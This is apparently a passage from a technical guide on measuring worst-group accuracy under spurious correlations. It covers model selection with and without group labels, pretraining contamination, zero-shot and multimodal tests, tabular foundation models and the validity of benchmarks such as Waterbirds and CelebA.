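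The stopping point matters as much as the hyperparameters. Idrissi and colleagues found that, over long training runs, worst-group accuracy peaked early and then fell for group DRO and both kinds of reweighting, while it stayed fairly steady for group subsampling. In their 360-epoch runs on Waterbirds, the best group reweighting networks came from epoch 3 and the best group DRO networks from epoch 6, while standard training did best at around epoch 257.

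Methods also differ in how sensitive they are to hyperparameter choice. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy differed by 15.7 points between the best and fifth-best settings for class reweighting, compared with 0.6 points for group reweighting. Across all four datasets, this gap never exceeded 2.7 points for methods that train with group labels. These methods need fewer tuning trials, so they have an advantage when the tuning budget is small.

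### Where the group labels are

Yang and colleagues distinguish three settings by which data have group labels.

| Group labels on | What the developer can do |
|---|---|
| Training and validation images | Train with the groups and choose by worst-group accuracy |
| Validation images only | Train without the groups but choose by worst-group accuracy |
| Neither | Train and choose using class labels alone |

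Computing the final worst-group accuracy requires group labels on the test set in all three settings.

A method advertised as working "without group labels" often belongs in the middle row. JTT is the standard example, since it trains on class labels but developers usually tune it with validation group labels. Idrissi and colleagues state that every method in their comparison, including standard training, needs a group-labelled validation set. Mussard and colleagues call four of their seven methods unaware of groups but tune all seven with group labels.

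*ProME* accurately describes its method as group robustness without training-group labels, but the method uses the group-labelled validation set four times: to track the best network during training, to fit the final layer, to set the penalty on that layer, and to choose among the finished networks. *ProME* does disclose how each method uses validation groups, in a column of its results table. Only two of the methods listed there use no group labels at all.

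Using validation group labels to choose hyperparameters and stopping points can account for much of a method's apparent gain. *ProME* lists standard training without group labels at 46.9% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, while Idrissi and colleagues got 79.7% from standard training when they used validation group labels to make these choices. They also searched more settings than many earlier comparisons did, so the labels don't explain the whole difference. Still, comparing a method tuned on validation groups with the 46.9% baseline credits the method with some of what the labels contributed.

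### Labels for training and labels for choosing

Idrissi and colleagues measured how much the validation labels helped by selecting the networks again, this time by average validation accuracy. The table gives mean test worst-group accuracy over their four datasets.

| Method | Group labels in training | Chosen by worst-group accuracy | Chosen by average accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | no | 73.5% | 57.9% | 15.6 |
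| JTT | no | 74.1% | 54.4% | 19.7 |
| Class reweighting | no | 76.2% | 63.1% | 13.1 |
| Class subsampling | no | 69.6% | 45.2% | 24.4 |
| Group reweighting | yes | 78.4% | 61.2% | 17.2 |
| Group subsampling | yes | 78.8% | 68.4% | 10.4 |
| Group DRO | yes | 80.5% | 65.6% | 14.9 |

The mean drop in this experiment was 16.5 points. Yang and colleagues cite it as showing a drop of over 20 points, but only class subsampling dropped that much.

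When group labels were used only to choose the model, the best method scored 76.2%. When they were used only for training, the best method scored 68.4%, lower than standard training with the model chosen by worst-group accuracy. When validation labels were available, adding training labels raised the best score by only 4.3 points. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels matter most for choosing the model.

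That conclusion depends on how the developer would choose a model without the group labels. Average accuracy is about the worst rule available, and validation labels add less when compared with a better one. Yang and colleagues compared having validation labels with having no group labels, where they chose models by worst-class accuracy. Averaged over all their methods, worst-group accuracy was less than 2 points lower without the labels. In their experiments, group labels on the training data greatly helped methods that use groups, such as group DRO, and made no difference to standard training or JTT.

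### Rules that need only class labels

Yang and colleagues also compared rules that decide when to stop training without using group labels. They applied each rule to the validation scores of many trained models and measured how far the chosen checkpoint fell short of the oracle checkpoint, the one with the best worst-group accuracy. The first column of losses gives this shortfall averaged over six datasets. The other two give separate averages for the datasets that Yang and colleagues list as having class imbalance and for those they don't.

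| Rule for choosing the checkpoint | Loss on all six | CelebA, CheXpert, CivilComments, MIMICNotes (class imbalance) | MetaShift, MIMIC-CXR (no class imbalance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Highest class-balanced accuracy | 2.7 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Smallest gap between class accuracies | 2.7 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Highest worst-class F1 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| Highest overall AUROC | 8.4 | 10.2 | 4.9 |
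| Highest overall accuracy | 15.0 | 20.8 | 3.5 |

The F1 score for a class combines the share of that class's examples that the model correctly identifies with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct.

Worst-class accuracy is the best of the six rules on average, and overall accuracy is the worst by a wide margin. Most of that margin comes from the datasets with class imbalance. On CheXpert, selecting by overall accuracy lost 30.9 points, while selecting by worst-class accuracy lost 0.4. On MetaShift, where cats and dogs are about equally common, the losses were 1.9 and 1.5 points. The comparison is therefore strong evidence for worst-class accuracy when the classes are imbalanced, but much weaker evidence for other data.

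Class imbalance matters because a network trained on few blond people tends to predict "not blond" in unclear cases, which hurts both blond women and blond men. When a later checkpoint predicts "blond" more readily, accuracy usually rises for both groups and for the blond class as a whole. Worst-class accuracy tracks worst-group accuracy as long as the groups within the class rise and fall together. But it hardly measures blond men directly, since they are only 182 of the 3,056 blond people in the CelebA validation set. Selecting by worst-class accuracy would therefore favour a change that helped blond women and hurt blond men. Worst-class accuracy also loses most on CelebA, at 5.0 points, slightly more than class-balanced accuracy does.

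The rule can fail in simple cases. Suppose there are two classes of birds with 2,000 validation photographs each. In each class, 1,900 photographs show a bird on its usual background and 100 show one on the other background. A developer has to choose between two checkpoints, each of which is as accurate on one class as on the other.

| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the usual background | 99% | 95% |
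| Accuracy on the unusual background | 40% | 85% |
| Accuracy on each class | 96.05% | 94.5% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 40% | 85% |

Worst-class, overall and class-balanced accuracy all select checkpoint A. The three metrics are equal here because both classes have the same accuracy at each checkpoint. In all three, each point gained on the usual background outweighs a loss of up to 19 points on the unusual one. No rule based on class accuracies can detect that loss, because it is the same for both classes.

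MetaShift has balanced classes and a spurious attribute, but its smallest group is 8.6% of the training set, so it is a mild version of this case. MultiNLI would be a harder test because its three classes are equally common and its smallest group is 0.7% of the training set.

### The Waterbirds validation set

Suppose the same developer had a validation set built like that of Waterbirds, with each class split evenly between the backgrounds. Checkpoint A would score 69.5% on each class and checkpoint B 90%, so the developer would choose B by either worst-class or overall accuracy. The developer would not have used any group labels, but whoever balanced the validation set had to know the background of every image.

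A Waterbirds score from the setting with no labels therefore still benefits from group information that a real project usually wouldn't have. Mussard and colleagues also balance their validation sets, which creates the same problem. Idrissi and colleagues may underestimate how much is lost when choosing by average accuracy, because Waterbirds is one of the four datasets they averaged over.

The even split also provides 133 validation images of waterbirds on land, compared with about 13 in a skewed set. With 13 images, each one accounts for 7.7 percentage points of the group's accuracy. If two classifiers have true accuracies of 90% and 80% on this group and their errors are independent, the worse one scores at least as high as the better one about 33% of the time with 13 images and about 1% of the time with 133.

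Larger groups don't remove the problem when there are many candidates. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 settings per method and could stop after any pass through the training data. If 50 classifiers all had a true accuracy of 88% on blond men and their errors were independent, the best of them would score about 93% on the 182 validation portraits by luck. The classifiers are tested on the same portraits, so their errors overlap and the inflation is smaller. But the winner's validation score is still too high, and a lead of two or three points on validation is weak evidence that one setting is better than another.

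Validation images are also useful for fitting the final layer. *ProME* reports an experiment that kept one network's features fixed and retrained its last layer on group-balanced data from either the training set or the validation set. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 92.5% with validation images and 73.8% with training images. On CelebA, which has 1,387 training images of blond men, it was 89.4% with validation images and 87.6% with training images. The Waterbirds training set has only 56 waterbirds on land, and the network had already fitted its features to them. A project with that few rare images and a skewed validation set shouldn't expect last-layer retraining to match the published Waterbirds results.

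### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Mussard and colleagues (2025) and *ProME* (2026) both propose new rules for choosing a model, but the rules still need validation groups. Mussard and colleagues choose the model with the highest mean accuracy on the few worst groups, and report that this gives better final worst-group accuracy when there are many groups.

*ProME* ranks the saved networks only after last-layer retraining, because a network with a poor final layer may have good features. In one experiment, four versions of its training procedure differed by 12.2 points in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds before retraining and by only 1.25 points after it. The version that ranked last before retraining was no longer last afterwards, so discarding it based on the earlier score would have meant losing a good network.

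On CelebA, choosing from several checkpoints gave 89.3% worst-group accuracy after retraining, compared with 86.9% for a single checkpoint, a difference of about four portraits in the worst group. A pool of randomly chosen checkpoints did slightly better, at 89.9%.

This procedure fits the final layer on the whole validation set and then ranks the networks by their accuracy on the same images. A final layer can fit a few hundred images very closely, so some networks may rank higher partly because their features are easy to overfit. Ranking the networks on images not used to fit the final layer would avoid this.

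Without group labels, developers need a substitute for the groups when choosing hyperparameters and stopping points. *ProME* lists one method, XRM, that infers groups from the data and then trains with group DRO. XRM scores 88.1% on Waterbirds, 89.1% on CelebA and 72.2% on CivilComments, averaging 83.1%. JTT, which uses validation group labels, averages 79.0% in the same table. If XRM's result holds up elsewhere, developers could do without validation group labels on these datasets. However, the scores come from XRM's own publication, the table has no error bars, and groups inferred by other methods have matched the true groups poorly on CelebA.

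### Procedure with labels on training and validation images

1. Choose the score before training. Use worst-group validation accuracy, or the mean of the few worst groups if there are dozens.
2. Count the smallest validation group. If it has only a dozen or so images, move some labelled images from training to validation, or use cross-validation, in which each part of the labelled data takes a turn as the validation set.
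3. Give every method the same number of trials, including standard training and group subsampling. Save checkpoints often in the first few passes.
4. Retrain the best few settings with new random seeds and compare their mean validation scores. A single best run out of hundreds is partly luck.
5. Score the chosen network on the test set once, and report that figure instead of the validation score.

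### Procedure with labels on validation images only

1. Choose hyperparameters and checkpoints by worst-group validation accuracy, and use the same rule for the baselines.
2. If the method also fits a final layer on validation images, divide those images in two. Fit on one part and rank the candidates on the other.
3. Include last-layer retraining of a standard network as a baseline, since it can use the same labels.
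4. Report how many validation images had group labels and what each label was used for. If the validation set is more balanced than the training set, report that too.

### Procedure with no group labels

1. Choose by worst-class accuracy on a validation set with the same make-up as the training data. Don't use overall accuracy, and don't balance the validation set with information the project wouldn't have.
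2. Compare the class sizes. If they are nearly equal, worst-class accuracy gives little protection against a failing group within each class.
3. Consider labelling a small sample by class. A developer who wants 100 blond men for validation would have to check about 10,900 random CelebA portraits, but only about 1,700 portraits already labelled blond. Sampling this way doesn't bias the group accuracies, because each group lies within a single class. The weak group could be in any class, so every class needs a sample.
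4. If the test set has group labels, keep them out of every choice until the end. The alternative is to give up part of the test set for validation and follow the procedure for validation labels. On CelebA, this would leave 90 blond men for each purpose and widen the margin of error on the test score from about 4.4 points to 6.2 at 90% accuracy. Where average accuracy or a doubtful class-based rule is the only other option, that is usually a good trade.

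## Testing pretrained and multimodal models

For Waterbirds and CelebA, researchers usually fine-tune a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) still starts its baselines this way. The evaluator then has group counts only for the fine-tuning data.

Pretraining makes it harder to say that a group is rare. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set (56 images), but that figure covers only the fine-tuning data. LAION-2B, a pretraining collection of 2.32 billion captioned web images, would contain about 2,300 waterbirds on land if one image in a million showed one, about 40 times as many as the Waterbirds training set. Finding the real number would require searching the whole collection. A group that is absent from the fine-tuning data may also have appeared in the pretraining data.

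### When "unseen" subclasses were in the pretraining data

BREEDS shows the problem most clearly, because a network pretrained on ImageNet with labels has already been trained to recognize every target subclass as its own class. If a developer fine-tunes it on the source subclasses of fox and tests it on red foxes, the score measures how well it has retained what it learned about red foxes in pretraining. The network could do the task without fine-tuning if the evaluator mapped each original prediction, such as "red fox" or "kit fox", to its superclass.

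An evaluator who wants the target subclasses to be new has three options.

- **Train from scratch on the source subclasses.** Santurkar and colleagues did this. It is the simplest option, but the networks are weaker than the ones people deploy.
- **Pretrain on ImageNet without the target subclasses.** Living-17 requires removing 34 of the 1,000 classes, Non-living-26 52, Entity-30 120 and Entity-13 130. Each task needs its own pretraining run, and mislabelled photographs of the target animals stay in.
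- **Collect new subclasses.** These have to be absent from the pretraining data, which is hard to confirm for web collections. They have captions instead of class labels, and a caption may not name the species in the picture.

Otherwise the evaluator can use any pretrained network and describe the result as transfer to subclasses that had no labels in fine-tuning, rather than as generalisation to unseen subclasses.

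The same doubt applies to ImageNetBG, which Yang and colleagues list under unseen attributes. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 for this dataset, so the swapped backgrounds were new only compared with the fine-tuning images.

Waterbirds has a milder version of the problem. Its birds come from CUB, and some CUB images also occur in ImageNet, according to CUB's download page, so a network pretrained on ImageNet may have trained on CUB test photographs. This could inflate Waterbirds scores a little by making some birds easier to recognise, although the network would have seen them on their original backgrounds. The overlap matters less when comparing two methods that start from the same network than when comparing an ImageNet network with one pretrained on web images, because the overlap probably differs between those two networks.

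### Fine-tuning and last-layer training on BREEDS

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared three ways to adapt a pretrained model: updating every parameter (full fine-tuning), training only the last layer on frozen features, and training the last layer first and then fine-tuning the whole network. All three used labelled images from the source subclasses only, whereas Santurkar's team retrained the last layer on target images.

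They used a ResNet-50 pretrained with MoCo-v2, a method that learns from ImageNet photographs without their labels. The first row of the table shows Santurkar's ResNet-50, which was trained from scratch.

| Method | Living-17 source | Living-17 target | Entity-30 source | Entity-30 target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 92.4% | 58.2% | 89.3% | 51.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 97.1% | 77.8% | 93.6% | 60.7% |
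| Last layer only | 96.5% | 82.2% | 90.6% | 63.2% |
| Last layer, then full fine-tuning | 97.8% | 82.6% | 93.7% | 62.3% |

Pretraining adds 20 to 24 points to target accuracy on Living-17 and 10 to 12 on Entity-30. Part of that gain probably comes from photographs of the target subclasses in the pretraining data. Kumar and colleagues likewise assume in their theory that the pretraining data cover inputs from both domains. Their results therefore show how to preserve features that already suit the target groups, but are weaker evidence about groups missing from the pretraining data.

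Last-layer training beats full fine-tuning on the target subclasses of both tasks, by 4.4 points on Living-17 and 2.5 on Entity-30. Full fine-tuning is better on the source subclasses, so a developer who chose between the two by source validation accuracy would pick the one with lower target accuracy on both tasks.

Kumar and colleagues explain this with a linear model whose output is $v^\top Bx$, where $Bx$ is the features computed from an input $x$ and $v$ is the final layer. Fine-tuning changes $B$ only in directions that occur in the training inputs. Features in other directions stay the same, while the final layer adjusts to the features that changed.

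An invented example with two inputs and one feature shows the effect.

1. The correct output is $2x_1+2x_2$. The pretrained feature is $x_1+x_2$, so the only thing missing is a final-layer weight of 2.
2. In the training data $x_2$ is always zero. It might stand for a colour that no source fox has.
3. Last-layer training raises the weight from 0 to 2 and gets every input right, including new ones where $x_2$ isn't zero.
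4. Full fine-tuning changes the weight and the feature together. It ends with a weight of about 1.25 and a feature of $1.6x_1+x_2$.
5. Its output is then $2x_1+1.25x_2$. This fits the training data exactly but is wrong whenever $x_2$ matters.

If fine-tuning starts with the last layer's weight already at 2, the training error is zero and the weights don't change, which is why it may help to fit the last layer first. Averaged over ten tests of distribution shift, accuracy on the shifted data was 68.9% for fitting the last layer and then fine-tuning the whole model, 66.2% for fitting the last layer alone, and 59.3% for full fine-tuning alone. On Entity-30, the two-step method scored 0.9 points lower than fitting the last layer alone, a difference within the error bars.

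The measurements fit the theory only loosely. The theory predicts that full fine-tuning changes the features of source images more than those of target images. On Living-17, full fine-tuning moved source features by an average distance of 0.0188 and target features by 0.0167, almost 90% as far. Fitting the last layer first had a clearer effect, cutting both distances to about a twentieth.

Last-layer training also needs good features. When Kumar and colleagues switched to MoCo-v1, an earlier version whose ImageNet accuracy was 10% worse, full fine-tuning scored 71% on Living-17's target domain and last-layer training scored 66%. Either method could be the stronger baseline for a new network, so all three methods belong in the comparison.

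### Larger and more varied pretraining data

Yang and colleagues also varied the pretraining data while keeping the evaluation the same. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches. They chose each network by worst-group validation accuracy. The last column shows the accuracy after retraining the last layer with DFR.

| Pretraining data | Images | Standard training | With DFR |
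|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, class labels | 1.2 million | 51.2% | 80.4% |
| ImageNet-21K, class labels | 14 million | 69.9% | 87.2% |
| SWAG, Instagram hashtags | 3.6 billion | 82.7% | 87.5% |
| OpenAI's CLIP data, captions | 400 million | 40.4% | 78.2% |
| LAION-2B, captions | 2.32 billion | 39.6% | 75.5% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that larger and more diverse pretraining datasets raise worst-group accuracy, and that the pretraining dataset was the biggest influence they found. The first three rows support this strongly, with a gain of more than 31 points under standard training. Accuracy on NICO++ rises in the same order, from 20% to 48% to 50%. The gain is smaller on CheXpert's X-rays, from 40.4% to 47.5% to 48.7%, and a ResNet-50 pretrained on the smallest dataset beat all three there, at 59.2%.

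The caption-trained networks did worst despite pretraining on hundreds of times as many images as ImageNet-1K contains. Their weakness is mostly in the final layer, since DFR, which retrains only that layer, raises the OpenAI network from 40.4% to 78.2%. Full fine-tuning may have damaged good features, as it did in Kumar et al.'s experiments. The hyperparameters may also have suited these networks badly, because the published search ranges for image models are listed under ResNet. A low score after fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence that a pretrained network can't tell waterbirds from landbirds.

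### Zero-shot tests of image-text models

CLIP and similar models can classify images without any training on the task. They have two encoders, one for images and one for text, which turn their inputs into lists of numbers called embeddings. Pretraining brings the embeddings of an image and its caption close together. A zero-shot test on Waterbirds uses this closeness to classify images.

1. Write a text prompt for each label, such as "a photo of a landbird" and "a photo of a waterbird", and compute its embedding.
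2. Compute the embedding of each test image.
3. Give the image the label whose prompt is nearest:

$$f(x)=\arg\max_{c}\ \cos\big(\phi_I(x),\phi_T(t_c)\big)$$

4. Compute worst-group accuracy as for any other classifier.

Here $\phi_I$ and $\phi_T$ are the image and text encoders, $t_c$ is the prompt for label c, and the cosine measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. Evaluators often write several prompts per label and average their embeddings.

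Changing the wording of the prompts is partly like moving a decision threshold. If a new wording brings the "waterbird" prompt closer to every image, the model answers "waterbird" more often. Suppose the difference between an image's similarities to the two prompts is normally distributed within each group, and the new wording shifts it by half a standard deviation.

| Group | First wording | Second wording |
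|---|---|---|
| landbird on land | 93.3% | 84.1% |
| landbird on water | 57.9% | 38.2% |
| waterbird on land | 57.9% | 75.8% |
| waterbird on water | 93.3% | 97.7% |
| **Group-balanced accuracy** | **75.6%** | **74.0%** |
| **Worst-group accuracy** | **57.9%** | **38.2%** |

In this invented example, the average barely moves while the worst group loses almost 20 points. The word "waterbird" could also make the prompt match pictures of water more closely, which would lower accuracy for both groups with unusual backgrounds. *SAGE* (2025) uses prompt selection as its method. It tests three sizes of CLIP and a similar model, ALIGN, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and reports higher worst-group accuracy for its selected prompts than for random selection or for averaging many prompts.

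Prompts are settings, so the evaluator should choose them on validation data and report them in full. Someone who tries 20 wordings and keeps the one with the best worst-group accuracy has used group labels, even though the model was not trained on the task.

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, ran zero-shot tests on 194 public image-text models with between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters. For CelebA, they used prompts such as "a photo of a person with golden hair" for the blond class and prompts naming other hair colors, such as black, brown or red, for the non-blond class. They also tested the models on UrbanCars, where both the background and an extra object can mislead the model. Those prompts named types of car, such as "sedan" or "pickup", because the words "urban" and "country" could direct the model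 to the background.

They then ranked the models by size and by amount of pretraining data, and used Spearman correlation to compare those rankings with the models' scores. A correlation of 1 means two rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of pretraining data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

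ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor of worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83.0% and 85.0% had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4%. UrbanCars has two classes, so 31.2% is well below chance. Larger models did better mainly on cars in their expected surroundings. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when the background and the accompanying object both matched the car, and 0.16 when neither did.

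Sarridis and colleagues report that making a model larger, with everything else fixed, lowers UrbanCars worst-group accuracy by 4.2 points on average. But their 26 comparisons range from a 48-point loss to a 35-point gain, with a standard deviation of about 24, and many reuse the same models. The average is not distinguishable from zero, so this is evidence that larger models bring no reliable benefit, not that they do harm. The correlation between model size and UrbanCars accuracy also depends on prompt wording. It rose from 0.05 to 0.19, a value they mark as significant elsewhere, when they repeated the tests with 80 general-purpose prompt templates. The correlation with the amount of data stayed at about 0.5, so that finding depends less on wording.

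The study also attributes a 25-point gap on UrbanCars to curation alone, comparing models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered dataset, with models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. But DFNDR-2B comes from the project behind the MobileCLIP2 model family, and its scores are close to that family's averages, so the two groups of models probably differ in architecture as well. Models trained on two other datasets in the study, DataComp-1B (filtered) and CommonPool-1B (unfiltered), both average 62.0% on UrbanCars, but on CelebA the DataComp-1B models average 81.1% and the CommonPool-1B models 52.7%.

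CelebA allows a rough comparison of the three ways of using a pretrained network.

| Use of the network | CelebA worst group |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot, models trained on OpenAI's CLIP data (mean) | 70.6% |
| Zero-shot, SigLIP family (mean) | 87.0% |
| Zero-shot, best of 194 models | 89.2% |
| Last layer refitted on group-balanced validation images (*ProME*) | 89.4% |
| Full fine-tuning, standard training (Yang and Idrissi) | 57.6%, 79.7% |
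| Full fine-tuning, group DRO (Sagawa) | 88.9% |

The best zero-shot models use no CelebA training images, yet they match methods that train with group labels. However, the rows use different networks, and the 89.2% is the highest of 194 test scores, so some of it is luck. The model's pretraining data may also have included captioned photographs of the same celebrities.

The worst group may also change. The best model's worst-group accuracy was 89.2%, which is impossible for the 180 blond men in the standard test set, since 160 correct answers give 88.9% and 161 give 89.4%. Unless Sarridis and colleagues used other test images, the model's worst group was one of the three larger ones. An evaluator who checked only blond men, because they are rare in CelebA's training set, would have missed that group.

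### Multimodal language models

To compute group accuracies for a multimodal language model, evaluators ask it the same question about every test image and convert each text reply into a label. They should report the question and how they counted refusals and replies such as "I can't tell", because a model may refuse more often for some groups than for others.

*SpurLens* (2025) tests Qwen2-VL on CelebA by asking the yes-or-no question "Does the person in the image have blond hair?" Without any training on the task, the model scored over 96% on blond men, far above the figure for standard training. This is not necessarily its worst-group accuracy, since a model that answered "Yes" to every portrait would score 100% on blond men. *SpurLens* also finds that the hair colour is unclear even to people in many of the cases where the model disagrees with the label. For a model this accurate, CelebA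 may measure agreement with its annotators more than reliance on gender.

*A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) tests whether the written reasoning of multimodal models states that they used the spurious attribute. On Waterbirds, every model tested often cited the surroundings as a reason for its answer. On CelebA, many models mentioned gender, but none said they had used it to judge hair colour. Reading a model's explanations therefore cannot replace measuring its accuracy by group.

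That study pools blond men with non-blond women as the cases where gender is a misleading cue for hair color. In the full CelebA test set, non-blond women would make up 98% of this pool, so unless the sample was balanced, accuracy on the pool would barely reflect accuracy on blond men.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tests a wider range of spurious cues than these datasets do, and the best model it tested answered only 37.9% of the questions correctly. This figure is an average over questions chosen to involve misleading cues, so it can't be compared with a worst-group accuracy. The result does suggest that a high score on CelebA's single, well-known cue doesn't carry over to other cues.

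These three studies appeared between March and June 2025, so they don't cover later models. Wang's 2026 experiment on unedited CUB photographs is newer, but it measured accuracy after researchers had corrected the models' answers. Developers of a current system should run the group test themselves, on images that probably weren't in its training data.

### Tabular foundation models

Foundation models for tables make predictions about a new dataset using a context of labelled rows supplied with the query, usually without changing any parameters. Some, including TabPFN and TabICL, were pretrained on synthetic tables, so contamination is unlikely. For these models, "rare" again has a clear meaning, because the evaluator can count the groups in the context.

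Kim and colleagues tested several such models on five public datasets with two labels each, including census income and bank marketing records. For each recorded attribute, they formed four groups by combining the attribute with the label, then found the lowest group accuracy. They averaged these lowest accuracies across attributes. They also tested XGBoost, a standard method without pretraining, for comparison.

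| Model | Mean group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 72.9% | 46.0% | – |
| TabICL | 73.6% | 47.5% | – |
| TabPFN-3 | 73.8% | 47.9% | 72.6% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 74.4% | 49.3% | 71.5% |
| EXAONE Tabular | 73.7% | 47.7% | 69.5% |
| TabFM | 74.2% | 48.5% | 66.5% |
| Causilo | 74.0% | 48.6% | 63.6% |

TabPFN-3.5, TabFM and Causilo all date from 2026. Pretraining improved worst-group accuracy by at most 3.3 points over XGBoost, and every unadapted model scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

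Kim and colleagues traced the failure in TabPFN-3 to how the model uses its context, where it predicts by a weighted vote of the labelled rows. In a simulation, two groups each made up 45% of the context and two others each made up 5%. For a typical test row from a large group, 97% of the voting weight went to rows from its own group, compared with only 23% for a typical test row from a small group.

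To fix this, they train a small component, with 0.016% of TabPFN-3's parameters, to adjust those weights, using group DRO on groups estimated by clustering. The last column of the table shows the results. Ordinary fine-tuning of nearly all the parameters left worst-group accuracy at 48.0%, so most of the gain comes from the change of objective.

On census income data, the adaptation raised TabPFN-3's average worst-group accuracy over the three states tested from 66.8% to 71.1%. In Massachusetts, however, worst-group accuracy was already 77.0%, and the adaptation lowered it to 70.9%. It also lowered mean group accuracy there from 83.0% to 80.0%. A developer with data from one state would therefore need to compare both versions on that state's groups before choosing.

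## Judging what a higher worst-group score shows

Suppose a new method scores 92% on the worst Waterbirds group and the best earlier method scored 88%. Even if the lead is too big to be statistical noise, concluding that the new method makes models more robust requires several assumptions. The new method must beat the earlier one on other data, and accuracy within groups must capture the errors that matter. The rare group must look much the same in deployment as in the test, and the model must not have switched to another misleading cue. The gain must also be worth any accuracy lost on the other groups.

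### Whether other benchmarks agree

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared the worst-group accuracies that SubpopBench had published for different datasets. Scores on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with scores on CelebA and were negatively correlated with scores on NICO++. DFR, which retrains a model's last layer, was the best method on Waterbirds and the second-worst on NICO++.

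The DFR example is weaker than it looks. SubpopBench reports separate results for each level of access to group labels, and DFR scores highest on both datasets when no group labels are available. Bell and colleagues must have used another setting, because they quote means of 78.4% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on NICO++, while the means without labels are 74.4% and 31.5%. Standard training's score also varied by 4.1 points between runs on NICO++, so ranks there are unreliable.

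In *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (2023), Joshi, Xue and colleagues found a clearer reversal. They tuned eight methods and standard training on five image datasets. One was SpuCoSun, in which the model classifies places by type (such as recreational or residential) and the spurious attribute is an object that usually appears there. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

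| Method | Waterbirds | SpuCoAnimals | SpuCoSun |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARE | 91.6% | 61.6% | 62.2% |
| PDE | 90.3% | 70.1% | 67.6% |
| Group balancing | 88.1% | 69.9% | 69.9% |
| Group DRO | 85.7% | 67.1% | 65.5% |

SPARE was the best of the nine methods on Waterbirds and third from last on the other two datasets. It infers the groups, while the other three methods in the table use group labels in training. Like JTT, SPARE assumes that a network learns the spurious attribute very early. To test this, Joshi and colleagues made an easier version of SpuCoSun in which each type of place goes with one kind of object, such as golf balls, instead of three. SPARE then scored 66.3%, about the same as PDE's 66.0%. Networks learn the Waterbirds cue quickly, so a high score there is weak evidence that a method can handle cues learned more slowly.

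The gap between average and worst-group accuracy also grew with the number of groups. Averaged over methods, it was at most 5 points with four groups, nearly 10 with eight and 18 with sixteen. Joshi and colleagues point out that this can't be a controlled comparison, since changing the number of groups also changes the data in other ways.

### Three requirements for a valid benchmark

If benchmarks disagree, averaging over all of them may mix good tests with bad ones. Bell and colleagues propose that a benchmark for spurious correlations should meet three requirements:

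- **ERM failure.** Standard training should do much worse on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of its group accuracies.
- **Discriminative power.** Different methods should get different scores. They measure this by the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across 22 methods.
- **Convergent validity.** The benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and differently from dissimilar ones.

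The third requirement needs a measure of similarity. Mutual information won't do, because a network that works in greyscale, for example, can't exploit a correlation with colour, however strong it is. Bell and colleagues instead train one network in the standard way and another with group reweighting, and compare the probabilities that the two networks give to the true labels of the worst test group:

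$$K=\log\frac{P(Y_{\text{worst}}\mid X_{\text{worst}},M_{\text{reweighted}})}{P(Y_{\text{worst}}\mid X_{\text{worst}},M_{\text{standard}})}$$

A high K means that reweighting helps a lot, so the spurious correlation is a large part of what makes the task hard. Two datasets were built to check this. Citybirds is a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, and its K matched that of Waterbirds. AvP contains animals and plants from Asia and Europe. The continent is too hard to infer to be a useful shortcut, and K was low.

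They then measured how quickly each benchmark's agreement with the others falls as the difference in K grows. A valid benchmark should have a clearly positive figure in the last column.

| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Loss of agreement per unit of K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
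| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| AvP | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

ImageNetBG fails all three requirements, while MultiNLI and AvP fail only convergent validity. Bell and colleagues give no numerical cut-offs, so borderline cases require judgement.

The verdict on MultiNLI is doubtful. Bell and colleagues warn that K depends on the model, so a K from a text network can't be compared with one from an image network. CivilComments is the only other text benchmark they tested, and one comparison can't establish a trend. The MultiNLI figure and the better one for CivilComments must therefore rest on comparisons with image benchmarks. MultiNLI also separates methods well, which is a reason to keep using it. ImageNetBG fails more clearly, but Yang and colleagues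 list it as a test of unseen backgrounds, not of spurious correlation.

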